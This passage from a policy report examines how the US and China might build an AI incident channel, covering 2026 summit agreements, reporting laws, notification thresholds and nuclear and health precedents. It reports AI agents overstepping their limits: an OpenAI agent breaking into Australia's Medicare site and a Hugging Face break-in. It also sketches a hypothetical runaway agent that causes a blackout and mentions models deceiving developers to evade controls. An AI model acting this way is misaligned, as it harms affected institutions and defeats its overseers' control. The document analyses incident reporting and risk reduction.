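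Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang returned to the subject in September 2026 in a pair of Brookings essays, *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed red lines against letting AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also called for a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He wanted the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, because both could endorse the phrase while allowing their machines very different amounts of freedom.

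The red lines could make some calls harder. Once both governments had promised that no machine would attack nuclear command systems by itself, an American caller who reported that an American AI agent had done so would be admitting a broken promise. The promise would also make the call more urgent, because without the call the Chinese side would assume that a person had ordered the attack. An agreement could ease the problem by treating promptly reported accidents differently from concealed ones.

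### The two civilian designs

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has produced two designs that give civilians a larger role. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Elmgren and Koh wrote after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, proposes a voluntary line between civilian agencies. Officials would use it when, for example, an autonomous system malfunctioned, thieves stole an advanced AI model, or a compromised system attacked infrastructure in several countries. Elmgren and Koh sort such contacts into three tiers and count only events that need an urgent, large-scale response as incidents.

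The officials would exchange only technical facts, and would not argue about who was responsible, share intelligence or debate AI policy. The two states would use other channels to discuss clearly hostile acts by a state. Between emergencies, they would keep the line in use through routine exchanges.

The State Department could lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with leading AI developers. The department already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, whose director comes from the department and whose deputy is a serving senior officer. An AI centre could copy this arrangement, with a deputy from CAISI. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), Beijing's lead AI regulator, take part on the Chinese side. The ministry has the diplomats, and CAC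 has technical staff and close access to senior leaders.

An obvious American worry is that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to be roughly equally concerned about AI accidents, and they see signs of this. The US government tightened its oversight of advanced AI after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model. China's 2025 national emergency plan placed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

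A harder problem is that neither country has a well-developed domestic system for reporting AI incidents. During the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the US government could not have told Beijing the cause until OpenAI recognized the agents as its own. Elmgren and Koh favor starting negotiations anyway, since reaching an agreement will also take time.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed a permanent series of meetings where officials would agree on definitions, share routine information about AI risks and rules, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee military and non-military subgroups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The design adapts the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. Godek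 and Elmgren conclude from past US-China dialogues that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical.

The reviews are the most valuable part of this plan. Like the annual Incidents at Sea meetings, they would give the owner a chance to explain the cause and the repair, perhaps weeks after the first call. The two IAPS designs, both of which Elmgren worked on, are compatible because the dialogue could draw up the procedures that the channel would follow.

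### The designs compared

| Design | Who would run it | Incidents covered | What the two sides would exchange | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Autonomous Incidents Agreement | Armed forces | Encounters with autonomous military systems, mainly at sea and in the air | Information on deployments in disputed areas, questions about incidents, possibly live calls | Written rules of behaviour, which need not be legally binding |
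| AI hotline and incidents agreement | Operators of a new line or of existing hotlines | Military and civilian AI | Incident reports, perhaps notice of training runs and new military systems | An agreement modelled on that of 1971 |
| Kahl's list | Existing political and military channels | Unintended effects of AI-enabled military platforms | Standard incident messages, notice of exercises, testing principles | Pledges on human control of weapons and on NC3 |
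| Jiang's military hotline | Armed forces | Military AI incidents, including automated cyber exchanges | Whether an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation | Separate red lines on nuclear weapons, nuclear command and infrastructure |
| Voluntary civilian channel | Foreign ministries with technical agencies | Urgent incidents that threaten both countries, except clearly hostile acts by a state | Technical facts | Nothing enforceable |
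| AI Risk and Incident Dialogue | A coordinating group with military and non-military subgroups | AI risks and incidents of both kinds | Definitions, routine information, notifications, reviews | Regular meetings, with notification procedures still to negotiate |

### Soldiers or civilians

The case for a military line is strongest when the incident involves a ship or aircraft. The navy that owns a stray patrol boat has the facts and can radio other vessels nearby. A civilian official would have to get those facts from the navy and give them to a Chinese civilian, who would then have to find someone in the PLA. The boat could easily reach the Chinese warships before that happens. The US and Chinese militaries also have practice in discussing such encounters. The US Indo-Pacific Command described their November 2026 talks in Shanghai, held under the maritime agreement, as operator to operator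 (UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*).

States often cut military contacts first when relations worsen. Beijing cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Meetings under the maritime agreement did not resume until April 2024. China never formally suspended the DTL between the defence ministries, but Elmgren and Koh think it was effectively unusable during the dispute. They add that a DTL call requires 48 hours' notice, which would rule it out for most of the scenarios that worry people. A military line could therefore be unavailable during a confrontation over Taiwan, when an accident would be most likely to look like an attack.

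Elmgren and Koh admit that politics could disrupt a civilian line too. They also argue that a civilian line would give better access to expertise. An officer on an ordinary hotline may be able to relay that an AI agent has escaped from a test but not judge what it could do next. CAISI could ask the company, and CAC could pass the message to Chinese specialists without first sending it up through the political leadership.

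That last advantage is doubtful. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. If she is right, a regulator in Beijing would probably have to wait just as a military officer would. CAC's technical staff might still help the leadership decide faster by explaining what had happened.

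It is also unclear which civilians should be in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American agencies or groups of agencies that help govern advanced AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for diplomacy with China on AI risks. Responsibility in China is similarly divided among regulators, ministries, security services and the PLA. But China's Foreign Ministry has placed AI in its Department of Arms Control, whose director-general also co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain, and Washington has no equivalent office.

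The most serious gap in the civilian design is that it excludes clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state. The exclusion makes sense once officials know the cause, but American officials would not know it in the first hours of an intrusion into their power grid, and after Volt Typhoon they would probably suspect the Chinese state. They might then decide that the civilian channel did not apply, even if a Chinese company's runaway agent was responsible and Beijing could help find it. A better rule would let either side use the channel until it had good evidence of a deliberate attack.

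A military line would suit incidents involving stray vessels or interference with armed forces' networks, but a civilian line would better suit those involving companies' AI agents. Godek and Elmgren sensibly keep both, and would adapt the DTL and other defence channels for military AI in the physical world. Choosing a line for cyber incidents would still be hard, because the victim may not know whether a company, a criminal or an army owns the program it has found. The two lines would need a way to transfer cases, so that an official who received the wrong sort of call could pass it on instead of refusing it.

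### Doubts about cooperation

Some experts think the larger plans are too ambitious for current relations. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic in comments collected in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But her examples of narrow cooperation included an incident channel, along with exchanges on safety testing, scenario exercises and discussions of terminology.

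Xiao gives a fuller explanation in the essays with Sisson. She sees AI competition as a security dilemma, in which each state tries to make itself safer and frightens the other into doing the same. For example, American chip controls are meant to protect national security, but to Beijing they look like an attempt to hold China back. She concludes that the only way to make progress is to rebuild basic trust. Sun likewise expects even the best technical classifications to fail without trust.

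Others object to Washington setting the terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports incident reporting and crisis communication, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as a reason to treat civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security threats. A channel that used CAISI's definitions and extended to Chinese companies could raise both objections. A commentary published by Tsinghua CISS makes the related complaint that the United States was shaping much of the agenda. It says strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue, but takes the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that sustained communication had become more vital.

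Kahl answers such doubts by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear risks during the Cold War, when they trusted each other very little. An accident warning also requires less trust than sharing testing methods or announcing training runs, since it reveals little about the sender. The sceptics' stronger argument is that a truthful warning achieves nothing if the other government assumes it is a lie. If they thought poor relations would prevent any agreement on a channel, they were too pessimistic, because the governments reached one while still disputing access to advanced chips.

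### From Lima to Shenzhen

The first formal US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the Chinese summary made the same point. The statement did not help a government that had to explain a malfunction. The two countries held no more formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

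The subject came up again when President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). The official Chinese announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks.

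The United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel during Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Bessent had focused on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the wording in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

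China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Its sentence on the channel is almost identical to the American one, but uses "AI" instead of "SI". According to the American fact sheet, the two leaders had agreed to use the new term "SI", which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese wording. Both governments described a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. These differences are small, but officials who write an incident procedure will need a common vocabulary.

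The last item on the Chinese list is more important, because in it the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It appears separately from the AI channel, which might mean that Beijing expects different people to handle military incidents. But neither government has said publicly that the AI channel is civilian.

The leaders emphasized different dangers. Xi told Trump that the two sides should jointly guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent came closer to addressing the fear of a mistaken attack. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the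 governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. At one point in the interview he applied the principle to "any military decisions", but at another he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The broader version might cover a drone boat's decision to approach a warship, but the narrower one almost certainly would not.

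The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding also creates no known duty to report a machine that acts without a human decision.

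### The channel in December 2026

The two governments have not publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz pointed out on 26 September that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what kind of notice each side would give. A repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, with a Chinese company as the victim, might qualify as soon as somebody detected it, or only after serious damage. It might not qualify at all if the channel were only for government systems. The governments have also not said whether reporting would be voluntary, as Elmgren and Koh recommend, or required in some cases, as it was under the 1971 agreement.

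They have also not named an operator. Bessent has been the most prominent American official on the subject, but the Treasury would not necessarily be the one answering calls at night. There is no published response time and no indication of whether the link would use voice, text or both. Officials could settle such matters as they went along if the incident were an intrusion into a power network, but they would not have time to do so while a drone was approaching a ship.

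As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the channel is working. VOA noted in mid-November that Bessent's speech had left unclear whether the channel was operational. After Shenzhen, Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that the two sides would write an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase from the September agreement. The plan could cover the AI channel, but nobody has said it will.

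Military talks have been more regular, but the military memorandum is still unfinished. The two defence ministries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, about two weeks before the maritime talks in Shanghai. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that progress had been slow because of differing views within the US administration. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

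## From detecting an incident to deciding to call

Before a government can warn a rival about a runaway AI agent, someone has to tell that government. Staff at the company or military unit that runs the agent are usually the first who could notice. They have to report the incident to a national agency, the agency has to alert officials who deal with foreign governments, and those officials have to decide that the other side should know. If the agent's owner misses the incident, the victim's security staff have to notice it and report it upward. Military units report through their chain of command, but a company needs a legal duty or its own reason to report.

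A case from Australia in 2026 shows how long this can take even when nobody involved is a rival.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare site, where it read public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

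Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it only when its security team reviewed billions of past agent runs, and had documented it by 12 August. The company then waited four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but did not mention the breach, according to a Guardian report relayed in HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told parliament that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*).

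At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability", explained how the model had got in and offered a briefing. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and the minister responsible said it also received hoaxes (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). They found the email the following afternoon, a Friday, and began checking on Monday whether the vulnerability was real. On Tuesday, 15 September, they confirmed it and told the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September while in New York for the UN General Assembly.

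| Stage | Dates in Australia | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach | 19 June to 12 August | About 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Staff find the email | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| The prime minister's office hears | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

More than half of the delay passed before anyone knew there was something to report. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

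Kwon gave parliament two explanations for the four weeks after that. OpenAI wanted to understand more facts first, and its staff saw the matter as a technical one to raise with technical people. Both instincts are normal, and officials in Washington or Beijing would probably share them. Kwon said the company had learned that it was better to inform the affected party "even with partial information". It had also begun monitoring models in real time during tests, which let it alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

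OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Albanese called the direct implications of the breach minor. Even so, Australian government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. A government that had to explain a similar breach to a rival would have stronger reasons to agree on its account first, and more officials to consult.

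If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese investigators might have found an American intruder at any point that summer, and nobody in the United States could have explained the intrusion until mid-August.

On 10 November, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned after the breach. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that can penalize companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, and to consider making it a crime for companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Companies would also have to report misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by an AI system that nobody intended (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Companies that report in time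 can expect some protection from penalties, but the government has not said what the deadline will be (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

### Domestic reporting duties

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notifying the authorities had been at their own discretion. Most existing rules would not have required them to do so. Cybersecurity laws generally require the organization whose network suffered the incident to report it, but that organization may not know that the intruder is an AI agent or whose it is. AI laws require the developer, who is more likely to know, to report, but usually only for very serious harm.

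| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity reliability standards | Power companies, when an intruder compromises important grid systems | 1 hour after they determine this | In force |
| US securities rules | Companies listed on a stock exchange | 4 business days after they judge an incident material | In force |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Companies in 16 sectors | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Awaiting final rule |
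| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Energy, transport and other important organizations | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | In force through national laws |
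| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | In force since November 2025 |

CIRCIA would fill the largest gap in the American cybersecurity rules. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations. The agency missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final version and sent it for White House review on 1 October (Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*). According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), it should take effect in early 2027. The 72-hour reporting period starts when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so a company would not break the rule if an intrusion went undetected for a long time.

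No US federal law places a general duty on AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, although members of Congress have introduced bills that would. California's SB 53 requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or injury resulting from stolen or tampered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The second is death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Canberra. The report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may but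 need not pass such reports to the federal government.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without "undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Developers who sign the code commit to reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen.

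China's deadlines are the shortest. Once a power company reports a major incident, the agency that supervises it has half an hour to notify CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. Separate rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California passed its law later.

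China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 also lists AI security among the emergencies that require "mass monitoring and prevention". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which it defines as events that could kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. The plan guides what the government does in an emergency. A company testing an agent would find its own duties in the cybersecurity and AI rules, which were written mainly to address hacked networks and illegal content.

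Outsiders cannot easily tell how well Chinese companies comply. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information about new risks from their products. But a company can report such information to its regulator without publishing it.

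Stricter duties may also make companies more careful about what they write down. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary American reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards but does not punish companies. Reports would be confidential, as they are in a US system for pilots to report safety problems. The Medicare case suggests that voluntary reporting will not be enough, since OpenAI had to invent a standard as it went along. But a mandatory system could also protect people who come forward, and Australia seems to be moving in that direction.

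### Whether domestic reporting must come first

Paul Triolo, who works on China and technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the two governments would first need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. This order is sensible because a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Asia Society similarly argues that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless some government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize action.

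Elmgren and Koh favor starting negotiations before reporting systems mature, because waiting "may take too long". The delay in applying the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) supports their concern. Congress passed it in 2022, and more than four years later no company has had to file a report under it.

Triolo's objection is stronger as a warning about the limits of an early channel than as a reason to delay one. In the Medicare case, even a perfect hotline would have carried nothing useful before August. But governments already know what their own armed forces are doing, so they can warn each other about a stray drone boat without relying on company reports. A victim state can also use the line to ask a question, which the other government can pass on to its AI companies. A channel would be worth having for those two uses to start with, while reporting laws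 catch up.

### Thresholds for telling another country

Elmgren and Koh count an event as an incident only if it needs an urgent, large-scale response, which excludes slow problems such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job. But the event only has to endanger life or property, so officials could call before anyone had been hurt.

Their three tiers would govern when and how officials use the channel. Their preliminary post does not describe each tier, but it draws on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The forum's slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuous exchange in all directions that helps people learn and prevent accidents. They describe incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority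 about a particular event, and incident response as dealing with that event. If the tiers follow this pattern, officials would discuss an agent's near miss at a routine exchange, send a notice about an agent loose in a foreign network, and work together if the agent was still spreading.

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, offer a more detailed procedure with eight criteria. Officials first check that AI helped to cause the incident and that the incident is within scope, which excludes military use. Any of three conditions then triggers immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control. Officials assess other incidents further for severity and spread. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI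 incident response* (2026), the paper behind the proposal, they then escalate the incident for international coordination, send an alert to share information, or discard it.

Gomez and Machado tested the procedure on real incidents and compared it with the EU AI Act and SB 53. They found that rules that require confirmed harm can apply too late for other countries to help, since a developer who discovers that someone has stolen a model may never see what the thief does with it. They also warn that some legal thresholds are impractical under time pressure, because few engineers could quickly decide whether an incident infringes EU laws on fundamental rights.

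Excluding military use from a US-China channel would be awkward, because a victim that does not know whose agent it has found cannot tell whether the procedure applies.

### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Two older treaties also address when a government has to tell others about something embarrassing. The first is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected radioactive material.

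The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state. The government must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must send further information, including the assumed or established cause, as it becomes available. Each state names a contact point available around the clock. States may choose whether to report other nuclear accidents, including those involving weapons, though the five recognized nuclear powers said they would report those too.

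An AI agreement could borrow two of these features: the duty covers companies' accidents as well as the state's own, and a government can notify before it knows the cause. The rest would be harder to copy, mainly because other countries can detect radiation from a distance. Sweden could measure the fallout and work out roughly where it had come from, whereas nobody outside OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach for almost three months.

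The International Health Regulations, which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, have a more flexible threshold. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice. For other events, national officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
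4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Officials should assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. WHO can also ask the government about information it receives from elsewhere, and the government then has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply.

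Officials find it hard to apply these questions consistently. Haustein and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, asked national contact offices to assess ten invented events. When an expert panel thought an event should be reported to WHO, a median of 82% of the offices agreed. When the panel thought it should not, only 51% agreed, so officials erred towards telling WHO too much, at least in this exercise.

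### An intrusion into a power company

The health questions need two changes to work for AI incidents between rivals. The third can become whether the system has entered, or could enter, another country's networks, and the fourth whether the other government might mistake the event for an attack.

The table uses the earlier case of a Chinese company's stray agent in the American power grid to compare the adapted questions with three other thresholds. These are any unauthorized access to a system in the other country, which Triolo considers a likely trigger; the IAPS definition; and the strictest, serious physical or economic harm, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on. In this example, the agent enters a power company's office network on a Monday, and the agent's owner notices the same day. On Thursday the agent reaches a computer from which engineers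 control the grid. On Saturday it changes a setting and cuts power to a city, including a hospital. The first row adds a much smaller incident for comparison.

| Event | Any unauthorized access | Two of four questions | IAPS definition | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads private files on a university's website | Notify | Probably no notice | No notice | No notice |
| Monday: agent is in the power company's office network | Notify | Notify | Probably no notice | No notice |
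| Thursday: agent reaches a control computer | Notify | Notify | Probably notify | No notice |
| Saturday: blackout | Notify | Notify | Notify | Notify |

Under the strictest threshold, Beijing does not call until the blackout, when American officials are already asking whether China has attacked them. The same message on Monday would have been much easier to believe, and the power company could have used it to find the agent before it reached the controls.

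The lowest threshold could also produce too many notices. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations around the world about incidents involving its agents. If companies in both countries produced notices at that rate, officials could miss the one about a power grid among dozens about websites. Using the four questions to decide when to call reduces this risk. On Monday the answers to the second, third and fourth questions are yes, even though the agent has done no damage. For the university website, only the third is clearly a yes, because such break-ins are no longer unusual. The Medicare breach, apparently the first of its kind against a government, would have warranted a call in June based on the second and third questions, but the same breach might not a year later.

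A reasonable compromise would be to require immediate notice of any agent found in a power grid, a hospital or a military network, and to report smaller cases together at regular intervals. Melanie Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The regular reports could go to technical staff, who would learn what the other country's ordinary accidents look like.

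### How well states have kept the health rules

Governments have followed the health regulations unevenly. The regulations were revised in 2005, after China did not report an outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, until February 2003, though it had begun in November 2002. The new rules worked well in their first big test, in April 2009, when the United States reported its first two cases of a new H1N1 influenza virus to WHO within days of identifying them.

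Many governments could not have done the same. The regulations required every country to be able to detect, assess and report outbreaks by June 2012, but by late 2014 only 64 of 196 countries had told WHO that they met the minimum standard. This is Triolo's problem in another field, though the regulations were still useful to countries with working systems.

The early days of COVID-19 were a harder test. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website. WHO asked Beijing for information on 1 January and got it on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. A delay of a day or two past the deadline would be too long in most of the scenarios for AI incidents.

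Governments also have reason to expect punishment for reporting an incident. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. A Chinese official who reported that a company's agent was in an American power grid might expect new sanctions on that company, and an American official might expect Beijing to ban an American firm's products. The two governments could encourage early calls by promising not to impose such penalties for accidents that the owner's government reports promptly and helps to stop. They could also copy WHO's right to ask, so that a government that finds a strange agent in its networks can ask the other about it and expect at least an acknowledgement within hours.

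## The message and the route it takes

Once officials have decided to warn a rival, they can speak or write. The US-China leaders' link and the DTL are both for speaking.

### Voice, video and text

A phone call is fast once the right two people are on the line, but getting them there takes time. Each end needs an interpreter, a briefing and someone senior enough to answer questions. Interpreting sentence by sentence roughly doubles the length of the conversation. Afterwards each side has its own notes, and an interpreter may have translated "malfunction" as something closer to "mistake".

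| | Voice | Video | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate once both people are on the line | Slower to set up, because both ends need an equipped room | Minutes to write, translate and read |
| Translation | Interpreters work live | Interpreters work live | Translators work from the original wording |
| Record | Notes or recordings, which may differ | Notes or recordings, which may differ | The same text at both ends |
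| Who can take it | Someone able to answer on the spot | Someone able to answer on the spot | A duty officer |

Voice does let a caller answer questions and correct a misunderstanding immediately. Freeman and McFarland recount that in the autumn of 2020 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, used the DTL to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not start a crisis before the election. But Milley was talking about the coming weeks and could choose when to call, which the operators of a runaway boat cannot do.

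Text also suits the way the Chinese government works. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which information flows down more easily than up, and junior officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence. A duty officer in Beijing therefore has good reason not to answer a call from a foreign government, but can accept a written message without saying anything.

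Ruhl favours a text link, partly because it is easier to protect from damage in a conflict, and suggests adding a way to acknowledge a message without formally replying. In the simplest version, the terminal in Beijing would automatically send back the message's number and time of arrival. The duty officer could then press one key to confirm that a person had read the message, and another after passing it to an agreed list of offices. Both governments would have approved these confirmations in advance, so the officer could send them without committing anyone to anything.

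The last confirmation is needed because a message can reach a government without reaching the people who have to act on it. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. For reasons still unknown, the notice never got to the crews of Russia's early warning system, and President Boris Yeltsin put the country's strategic forces on high alert, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). An automatic receipt from the Foreign Ministry would have reassured the Norwegians even though the crews had not received the notice.

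A recipient may also acknowledge a message without answering it. When a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in 2016, its crew acknowledged the American radio messages asking for the drone back and then ignored them. Still, a sender who knows a warning has arrived can stop repeating it and start on the next one.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Washington and Moscow have had a text link of this kind since 1988. They agreed to set up their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in September 1987, after several nuclear scares earlier in the decade. In September 1983, for example, the Soviet early warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted centres where the two sides could also manage incidents and discuss nuclear doctrine, but the governments settled for a secure line that carried the notices their treaties required.

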